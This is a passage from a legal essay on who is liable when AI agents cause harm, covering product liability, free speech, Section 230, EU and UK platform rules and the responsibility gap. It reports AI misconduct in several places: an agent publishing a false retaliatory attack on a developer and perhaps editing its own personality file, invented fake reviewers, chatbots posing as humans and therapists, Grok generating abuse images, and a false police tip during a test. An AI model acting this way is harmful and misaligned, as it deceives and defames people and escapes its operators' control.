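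Conway also addressed when the supplier of an underlying model might be liable. Florida law treats such a supplier like the maker of a component. The supplier can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building a sound component into the finished product and doing so made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the design of Character.AI and supplied computing power the app needed to run. Conway found these allegations sufficient, and contrasted them with an earlier case about car seats, in which designing the seats together with the carmaker did not amount to substantial participation.

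A company that sells the same model to every customer looks more like the seat supplier than like Google as Garcia described it. Unless the model itself is defective, the agent-software developer is easier to hold liable. That would change if the model company helped build the agent or adapted the model for it.

Garcia's warning claim also survived. Conway explained that a Florida claimant loses such a claim if they ignored the warning label or already knew the risk, but that Garcia did not have to show a history of heeding warnings. In a case about an AI agent, the developer would probably ask what the operator knew, and few operators could now say they didn't know that models make things up.

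The claim closest to deceptive media was brought under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, not product liability. Garcia alleged that the characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as licensed therapists. Conway let the claim proceed, finding that Garcia had adequately alleged that the human-like design misled her son. A similar claim could apply to AI agents with invented identities if the developer designed them to pass as human. The night nurse in the kettle review is a weaker case, because the model may have improvised her.

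No jury or appeals court tested any of this. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several other families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway's order is therefore an early ruling that other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

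### Is a model's output speech?

Character Technologies's main defence was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, says "a mountain of case-law precedent" supports the company. Courts have often dismissed negligence and product claims over films, games and other media that allegedly led people to kill themselves or others.

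Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as a beer vendor had invoked the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the output was speech. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters without explaining what made the two alike. She found Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) more helpful. Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when a social network lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

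*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, makes the strongest academic case for protecting AI output as speech. They accept that a program has no constitutional rights and rely on the rights of the company that trains the model and the people who use it. The company chooses what the model will and won't generate, and those choices may be expressive. Users also have a right to receive information and to use tools to compose their own speech, and the paper treats this as the more important ground. The Supreme Court similarly relied on the rights of recipients in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had rights.

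Peter Salib, another law professor, replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates anything when a model generates text. A game designer has a story to tell, but a general-purpose model can produce nearly any opinion, including many that neither its makers nor its users have thought of or would endorse. Salib argues that because nobody chose the words, they don't express anyone's view, and the Constitution has no speaker to protect.

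Salib's point is strong against the claim that the output is the company's own speech. That claim is also awkward for a developer, since a company that says its model's output expresses the company's choices will find it harder to deny that it made a false accusation. Salib's point is weaker against the argument from listeners' rights, which doesn't need a speaker with a view. If AI output had no protection, a state could ban chatbots from criticising the governor. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, therefore objects that Conway gave the issue only "a cursory analysis".

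Developers could be liable for false statements of fact whether or not a model's output counts as speech. If it is speech, a false and damaging accusation is still defamation, but the claimant has to prove the usual fault. A product liability claim that required no proof of fault for the same words would probably fail. If the output is not speech, the First Amendment would not stop a state from making developers pay for every false accusation, however careful they had been. It would also no longer require politicians and celebrities to prove actual malice.

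The two views also differ on harmless falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal, so a state could not ban all false AI output if that output counts as speech. They differ much less on the kettle review. The First Amendment protects advertising because it informs consumers, so it does not protect misleading advertising, such as a review attributed to a nurse who doesn't exist.

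A claim that the software lacked an approval step might avoid the constitutional dispute, because it concerns how the software publishes, not what it publishes. But a developer could object to a rule that requires approval only for posts about named people, since the software would have to check each post's content to apply it. Requiring approval for all public posts would be easier to defend in court but more inconvenient for operators.

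### Harm to reputation and to the wallet

Traditional product liability compensates people for bodily injury and for damage to property other than the product. Courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract and fraud law. A shopper who pays £30 for a bad kettle because of the nurse's review has lost only money. If the kettle scalds her, she has a product claim, but against the kettle's manufacturer.

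Defamation law governs claims for damage to reputation, and a claimant is no more likely to avoid its limits by calling the model defective than by alleging negligence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), when the preacher Jerry Falwell sued a magazine for emotional distress over a crude parody. The Court held that he still had to prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Shambaugh also has not reported the kind of injury that product liability normally covers.

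In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them like a compass, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, while a mushroom guide conveys ideas. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar to the charts. An AI agent that posts foraging tips could be classed either way, because it is a technical tool that publishes ideas.

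### Which model wrote it?

The claimant must also show that the defect caused the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and outsiders don't know which one wrote the attack. If four models each handled a quarter of the work and no log survives, the chance that any one of them wrote a given sentence is 25%. A civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible, which means a probability above 50%.

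American courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. But both hunters were in court and both had been careless. A claimant who sued four model companies would have to show that all four models were defective, not merely that any of them could have written the post.

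The claimant could often avoid the guesswork by demanding records. A company that sells access to a model may have its own log of the request and the output. The company would have no such log if the operator had downloaded the model and run it on their own computer.

Switching models does little to protect the developer of the agent software. Whichever model wrote the attack on Shambaugh, the OpenClaw software let MJ Rathbun publish it. A claimant who argues that OpenClaw should have required the operator's approval before posting therefore doesn't have to identify the model, but would still have to show that the operator wouldn't have turned that step off or approved the post without reading it.

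When the claim is about the model's training or a default instruction, rerunning the AI agent with and without that feature can help show whether it caused a false accusation. If the rates of false accusation with and without the feature are *r₁* and *r₀*, the feature accounts for roughly (*r₁* − *r₀*) / *r₁* of the accusations. This share is more than half only when *r₁* is more than twice *r₀*. Suppose a combative default personality produces 6 false accusations per thousand posts, and a neutral one produces 2. The personality then accounts for 4 in every 6, or 67%, which would favour the claimant. With rates of 3 and 2, it accounts for only a third. Courts have used this doubled-risk reasoning in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, because a civil claimant only has to show that their explanation is more likely than not.

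Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that somebody altered the product in a way they couldn't have foreseen. OpenClaw's developers could hardly use that defence for changes to the personality file, since they meant users to edit it. A model developer has a better argument, because it didn't supply the file and may never have seen the line about not standing down. If MJ Rathbun wrote that line itself, though, the software changed as its design allowed, without outside alteration, which shifts blame back towards whoever designed it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a system that keeps changing after release lacks the fixed design that product law usually examines.

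### Europe's new directive

The European Union has passed a law that settles part of what American courts are still working out. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces a law from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it extends the definition of "product" to software. This includes AI systems. Manufacturers are liable for defects even without proof of fault, and a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so they don't apply to the attack on Shambaugh.

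A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the agent's manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The operator of a hobby project normally doesn't. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that manufacturers also remain responsible for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates as long as they control the software.

The directive makes it easier to prove a case against an opaque system. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which might make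 the presumptions easier to trigger there. Courts will also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

These presumptions could greatly help someone who can't inspect a model, but only with the kinds of damage the directive covers, which are death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that the owner didn't use professionally. The directive excludes purely financial loss and damage to reputation alone. ActuIA contrasts this with a warning JPMorgan Chase gave in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any losses. A European in Shambaugh's position would have a claim only if the attack had made him ill.

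Even an illness might not be enough, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached that result under the old law. Its 2021 case concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended treating rheumatism by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is unclear whether courts will treat an AI agent's false post as information, like the column, or as a malfunction of the software that published it. Treating it as a malfunction seems more natural when the complaint is that the software should never have posted.

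Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many look likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith made the following count with fewer than four months to go.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
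| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria held a public consultation on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky reports that there was still no government bill before parliament five days before the directive's deadline. The delay matters to claimants because an EU directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until a state has adopted it into national law. In a country that is late, courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

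The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims for any harm that national law recognises, which could have included damage to reputation. It was probably the more useful of the two laws for deceptive media. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Nannini, a researcher, argues that the withdrawal made the law more complicated because companies now face 27 national regimes.

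Recent incidents involving AI agents have revived the argument over liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That answer is weak for individual victims, because the Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce and doesn't give people a claim for damages. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development too. A law that covered only products on the market might miss cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Claude sent during an internal Anthropic test, because a company's test set-up is hard to describe as such a product.

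### Developers who give their software away

OpenClaw is open-source software, so anybody may read, copy and change its code. The European directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company, rather than the volunteers who developed the software, is liable for the software's defects.

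The exemption is justified because volunteers earn nothing from their code and can't insure against every use of it, and many would stop publishing if a stranger's project could bankrupt them. But it can remove the most suitable defendant. In a case like MJ Rathbun's, the part most open to criticism is the software that posts without approval. If volunteers supply that software free and a hobbyist runs it, the only manufacturers left are the companies that sold access to the models. Parties can also dispute whether a project is commercial. Charging for the software makes it commercial, and taking users' personal data in exchange can too.

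American law has no general exemption for open source, but strict liability normally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products, so it probably doesn't cover a volunteer developer. A volunteer could still be liable for negligence. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but someone who never accepted the licence, such as the subject of a defamatory post, hasn't agreed to the disclaimer.

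### The proposed AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The claimant would have to show a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill counts a system's unexpected behaviour as part of its design, so a developer would find it hard to argue that a retaliatory blog post was an accident of training.

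The bill would also allow claims for harms that existing law mostly excludes.

| Harm | Traditional US product liability | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Limited | If medically recognised | Yes, including emotional distress |
| Financial loss alone | Generally no | No | Yes |
| Damage to reputation | No, left to defamation | No | Yes |

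Under the bill, a deployer (anyone who uses or operates an AI system) would be liable as a developer if they made a "substantial modification" to the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters what the system is for or how it works, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, adds that a deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss from the case a deployer who had neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it.

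This division works well for a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic system, but less well for AI agents, because an operator can do great harm while using the software as its makers intended. MJ Rathbun's operator filled in a personality file that OpenClaw provides for that purpose, which is neither a modification nor a misuse. Under the bill, the operator could leave the case if a solvent developer were available to sue, even though the operator chose the agent's temperament, its blog and its lack of supervision. Shambaugh could still sue the operator for defamation, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. If the developer were a group of volunteers with no money, however, the operator would take on the developer's liability for the design in addition to the operator's own. The bill's definition of a developer includes people who write code for personal use, and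 it makes no exception for open source.

The bill would probably face a constitutional challenge because it covers reputational harm. One of its findings says that it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech", but a claim for reputational injury usually depends on what somebody read. If courts treat a model's output as speech, the bill's strict liability for reputational harm would conflict with *Gertz*. The claims for careless design and poor warnings might survive, because they require fault. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

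## When is the platform that carries the material liable?

A person defamed by an AI agent may find that the agent's operator used a false name and that volunteers wrote its software. The platform that carried the post is usually easier to find and better able to pay damages, and it can take the post down, which may be what the person wants most. But American law gives platforms broad immunity for what others post, and European law gives them narrower immunity. Both immunities assume that someone other than the platform provided the material, and it can be unclear who that is when the material came from an AI agent.

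### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it moderated them. Under its main clause, no provider or user of an online service may be treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that services remain liable for information they developed themselves. Exceptions to the immunity include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

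A platform generally keeps this immunity even after it learns about a post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person posted advertisements for T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly while more advertisements appeared and strangers phoned him with threats. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune, although Zeran never found out who had posted the advertisements. A tavern owner, by contrast, can be liable for leaving a libel on the lavatory wall after a complaint.

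Winning a lawsuit against the author may not get the post removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over a defamatory Yelp review, and the trial court ordered Yelp to delete the review. California's Supreme Court held that Yelp didn't have to. Scott Shambaugh could therefore win a judgment against MJ Rathbun's operator and still be unable to make the blog's host remove the attack.

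### Contributing to what makes a post unlawful

A platform loses its immunity for a post that it helped to create or develop. The leading test comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The website matched people looking for roommates, and made them choose from set answers to state their preferences about a roommate's sex, sexual orientation and family status. Housing groups said this broke anti-discrimination law. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the court thought requiring these answers made the site something like a "co-developer" of them.

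Under the test quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008), a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Improving the content in general is not enough. The ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit* gives the court's contrasting example of a dating site that makes users enter their sex and race through drop-down menus. Such a site keeps its immunity as long as it contributes nothing to any illegality. Roommates.com also kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

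Losing immunity doesn't make a platform liable. In 2012 the same court decided that the housing laws didn't cover the choice of a roommate, so Roommates.com won in the end.

### An outside AI agent on somebody else's site

The shopping site that carries the night nurse's review is very likely immune. It supplied a text box and a star rating, neither of which required an invented reviewer. It would make little difference if the site knew that software had posted the review, since knowledge doesn't end the immunity.

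The site still has to show that the review came from "another" provider, and the AI agent probably doesn't qualify as one. It isn't a person, and a court would more naturally read "entity" to mean a company or other organisation. Treating the AI agent as the provider would also have the strange result that the kettle seller could claim immunity for what his own agent wrote, because Section 230 protects users as well as services.

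A claimant might instead argue that nobody provided the review, because the software doesn't qualify as a provider and the seller wrote none of it. That would leave the site with no other provider to point to. But "in whole or in part" is broad enough to cover a seller who gave the software the instruction and the login, and perhaps the developers too. The site only has to show that it wasn't responsible and that somebody outside it was, without saying who.

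The operator has more to gain from this uncertainty. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted another person's defamatory article was immune as a user. MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that a model company provided the words and the operator only let them through. But the woman in *Barrett* passed on an existing article, while the operator set up the blog, asked for frequent posts and ran the AI agent with a file that included the instruction to "call things out". If that file helped to produce the attack, it looks like a material contribution. An operator would have a better argument if they gave bland instructions and the model invented an accusation anyway.

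### The platform's own AI tool

Suppose the shopping site adds a button that writes reviews for its customers. A customer types "good kettle", and the tool adds that a rival's kettle burned down a house. The site's software supplied the statement that makes the review defamatory, so under *Roommates.com* the site would struggle to claim immunity. The customer may also be partly responsible, since the definition allows the same words to have more than one provider.

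Section 230 covers companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection stops at those activities, and said that an AI program that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond them. His remark isn't a ruling, but it fits the text of the statute.

A platform could reply that its tool is neutral, like a spellchecker, and that the user asked for the result. This is convincing if the tool only corrected the grammar of an accusation the customer typed, but much less so if the tool made the accusation up. Summaries fall in between. A summary that repeats a customer's false claim arguably only condenses it, while one that adds a claim no customer made has created something new. Wolf River's complaint against Google alleges that kind of addition.

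### A network built for AI agents

Only AI agents are supposed to post on Moltbook. The network probably wouldn't lose its immunity for that reason alone, because outside operators run the agents, and inviting agents to post contributes no more to a particular libel than inviting people does.

The network's instructions could matter more. As Simon Willison described at the time, AI agents joined Moltbook when it opened by reading a file from the site with instructions for posting and for checking back every few hours for more. These instructions go into the model's input along with whatever the operator wrote, so the network has a small part in producing each post. Directions on how to format a comment are neutral, but if the network instructed AI agents to expose hypocrites by name, it would be much closer to Roommates.com and its compulsory questions. If a network filled its pages with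 its own AI agents, their posts would have no outside provider.

### Notice and action in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts a host from liability for material it stores at a user's request, but only while it doesn't know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the material or block access to it. Anyone can send the host a notice identifying the material and explaining why it is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that ignores such a notice loses the exemption, and national law then determines whether it is liable. If the host removes the material, it must normally tell the person who posted it why, and all but the smallest platforms must let that person contest the decision.

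A European in Shambaugh's position could use this procedure without knowing who ran the AI agent. The notice would work best against invented details that he could disprove with a link, and badly against the claim that he was insecure, which is an opinion.

The platform's liability is less clear when its own AI wrote the post. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the DSA was built around information that one user provides and another requests. They cite an argument by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer that when a user prompts a platform's AI and the result goes onto the platform, the user and the platform have provided it jointly, so it falls outside the DSA. This would help a victim by removing the platform's exemption from liability, but the victim would lose the notice procedure, which is the quickest remedy.

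The argument is convincing about the exemption but less so about the rest of the DSA. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" that arise from their service and its related systems, and this duty doesn't depend on who provided a particular post. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission applied it to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission provisionally found that Meta didn't properly assess scams that use AI-made impersonations of public figures, or take adequate steps to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, often automatically. It could reach this view without identifying any of the scammers. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

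### Bots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's *Online Safety Act* requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly once they know about it. These duties cover content that users generate, upload or share and that other users may come across. "Illegal" here means criminal, so the Act does little for someone whose only claim is for defamation.

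Reed and colleagues doubt that the definition suits AI agents, because it seems to assume that a user meant to post something. They imagine a company that tells an AI public-relations service to promote its business. The service decides for itself what to write and post, and may prompt the platform's own AI to generate the material. They ask whether, in that case, a user has generated the content.

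Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content counts as a user's if it was made or shared with "software or an automated tool applied by the user", which covers a company that uses an AI public-relations service. A bot also counts as a user if it interacts with users' content and the platform doesn't control it, so the AI service could itself be the user that applies the platform's AI. Posts by outside AI agents on a network like Moltbook would also be user-generated content, even if no human ever posted there.

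It is harder to say whether the output of a platform's own chatbot is user-generated. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) says that the output of an account the platform controls isn't, whether a person or software runs the account. But if a user asked for the output, it is arguably user-generated, because the user applied an automated tool. This second reading seems better for an image that somebody requests and the chatbot posts publicly, but it doesn't fit what a chatbot posts unprompted.

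Many offences also require knowledge or intent, which a bot doesn't have. Winston Taylor says the Act doesn't expressly settle whether a bot's acts can be attributed to its provider or user. However, section 192 requires a platform judging a bot's content to consider the mental state of whoever "may be assumed to control the bot", or of the actual controller if the platform knows enough about them. The platform needs only reasonable grounds to infer that the elements of the offence are present.

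A platform can therefore treat a bot's fraudulent investment scheme as illegal without finding the fraudster, because anyone assumed to control the bot is unlikely to have posted it innocently. But if the real operator is identified and proves that they didn't know what the software was posting, the content may no longer be illegal under the Act when the offence requires intent, even though it is just as harmful.

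### Grok and X

One group of companies fills nearly every role in the case of Grok, an AI chatbot built into the social network X. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns both X and Grok's developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI). Grok also has its own X account, which replies publicly when users address it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users posted photographs of real people and asked Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses, and Grok published the results.

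The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that at least 23,000 of the pictures were child sexual abuse images (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

SpaceXSI blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued one of them, a South Carolina man it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while facing suits that hold the company itself responsible. Both the user and the company can be responsible "in part", because the user chose the victim and asked for the picture, and the company's model made it and its account published it.

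| Who is acting | Legal basis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened 12 January 2026; no provisional finding by its October update |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened 26 January 2026; still undecided in early December |
| UK Information Commissioner | Data protection law | Announced 3 February 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection law | Sued 23 November 2026 |

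In Britain, the same picture made by the same model can fall inside or outside the duties on illegal content, depending on where it appears. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. A chatbot is outside the Act altogether if it talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography. If it can generate pornography, it needs age checks, but the duties on illegal content don't apply to a picture that only the person who asked for it can see.

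Parliament has since given the government power to extend the Act to AI services, and ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026. It has also been an offence since 6 February to create or request an intimate image of somebody without their consent, but that law is aimed at people rather than chatbots.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X said in January that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images when users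 said outright that the subjects hadn't consented. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described a Wired investigation that found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website.

The European case depends partly on whether X had to count Grok among its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right, since Grok posts on X under its own name. If X could leave it out, any platform could reduce its legal risks by putting a dangerous feature in a separate company.

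The American states suing Musk's companies have avoided the question of who authored the images. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia alleges the companies left out safeguards that most major developers use, and misled consumers about the protections they had. Section 230 should be no defence to the claim of misleading consumers, because a company's statements about its own safeguards are its own words. Virginia also says that restricting image generation to paying users in January "simply made that generation profitable". It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation.

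### Removing material without finding its author

The strongest argument for platform duties is that removal works even if nobody finds the author. Since 19 May 2026, for example, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, or from somebody acting for them. Whoever makes the request must identify the image, state in good faith that the person shown didn't consent to its publication, and provide a signature and contact details. They don't have to say who made or posted the image, so the procedure is the same whether it came from a former partner or from an AI agent running unsupervised.

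The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but the Act gives a victim no right to sue a platform that ignores her. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. This is weak protection against AI because a model can make a slightly different picture each time, and the victim may have to report every one.

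Platforms may remove too much, because one that keeps an unlawful image risks a large penalty, whereas one that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune. Suppose the penalty is $50,000 and a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in lost goodwill. If *p* is the probability that a removal request is valid, removal is cheaper whenever 50,000*p* is more than 50(1 − *p*). This is true for any *p* above about 0.1%, so a platform that cared only about money would remove an image even if it thought the request was almost certainly invalid.

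Copyright law has had a similar procedure since 1998, and its record is worrying. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of automated removal requests, mostly to Google's search engine, and found that nearly three in ten were of questionable validity. The Take It Down Act has fewer protections than copyright law, since it doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image contest its removal. An operator could also tell an AI agent to protect his reputation and let it send removal requests for hours unsupervised.

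Lawmakers who extend removal rules to political speech can face legal challenges, as California did in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In 2024, Christopher Kohls made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice. California then passed two laws on deceptive election material. One required large platforms to block or label such material around elections, and the other let people sue those who distributed it. Kohls challenged both laws, and X and the satirical website the Babylon Bee brought their own challenges.

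In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He held that Section 230 overrode the platform law, because it would have made platforms liable for other people's videos, and that the law on distributors violated the First Amendment. He had first blocked most of the distributor law in 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". His Section 230 ruling doesn't threaten the federal Take It Down Act in the same way, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws but Congress can make exceptions to it.

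Intimate images and election videos also differ in how much a moderator can tell from the material. A moderator can usually decide whether to remove an intimate image by looking at it and at a signed statement from the person in it, and the public loses little if the decision is wrong. To judge a video of a candidate, a moderator must work out what is false, whether viewers would take it seriously and whether it is satire, with an election days away. Defamation is more like the election video. A rule requiring platforms to remove any disputed accusation within 48 hours would have helped Shambaugh, but it would also help bad builders get honest reviews taken down.

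In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website a defence against a defamation claim if it didn't post the statement itself. The site can lose that defence if the victim can't identify the author and the site mishandles a complaint. It has 48 hours to forward the complaint to whoever posted the statement, who then has five days to reply. If they don't reply, the site must remove the statement to be sure of keeping its defence. An author who wants the statement to stay up must give the site a name and postal address, but can refuse to let the site pass these on to the victim.

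This procedure would work well for AI agents. Software might answer the email, but the operator would have to give a real name to be entitled to keep the accusation online. MJ Rathbun's operator took six days to come forward, and did so anonymously. Under this rule, the host would have had good reason to delete the attack by then. The rule would mainly harm people who publish true accusations and have good reason to hide their identity even from the website.

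## Can the AI agent itself be blamed or sued?

An operator who took care, a volunteer developer with no money and a platform with immunity may all escape liability for the same false post. It may then seem natural to blame the AI agent that wrote it, but whether the agent can be blamed is a separate question from whether it can be sued. People blame each other for things they could not sue over, and courts order companies to pay damages without assuming that a company can feel remorse.

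### Matthias's argument

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which nobody could fairly take the blame. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts, including how the machine is likely to behave, and be able to act on that knowledge.
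2. The makers and users of ordinary machines have this control. A manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't work as specified, and a user is responsible for misusing it.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it meets in use. Its manufacturer can't predict what it will do and may be unable to inspect the rules it has learned.
4. The manufacturer and the user therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
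5. The machine isn't a fit subject of blame either, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias pointed out that some machines learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of how they work and aren't proof that anyone built them badly. He didn't think society would give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face the responsibility gap. HIIG raises the same worry about AI agents, because the more autonomous a system is, the harder it is to connect its output to a particular person.

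The third step describes an AI agent well, even though the model inside it usually stops learning before anyone uses it. The agent can still change through its saved notes, and MJ Rathbun may have rewritten part of its own personality file. The first step is the weak one because it doesn't settle how much a person has to foresee. Hardly any operator is responsible if they must foresee the particular sentence, but most are if they need only foresee that an unsupervised blog might carry false accusations.

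### Blame for taking the risk

A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it hits someone, but he had control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. An operator likewise chooses to connect an AI agent to a blog and let it run unsupervised. HIIG's system responsibility similarly concerns the decision to run a system that can produce harmful statements.

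Tracing answers much of Matthias's argument, but it makes the operator responsible for taking a risk, which may be a smaller wrong than making a false accusation. Suppose two people are equally careless in setting up identical AI agents, and only one of the agents libels somebody. Philosophers disagree about whether that agent's operator deserves more blame than the other, a problem they call moral luck.

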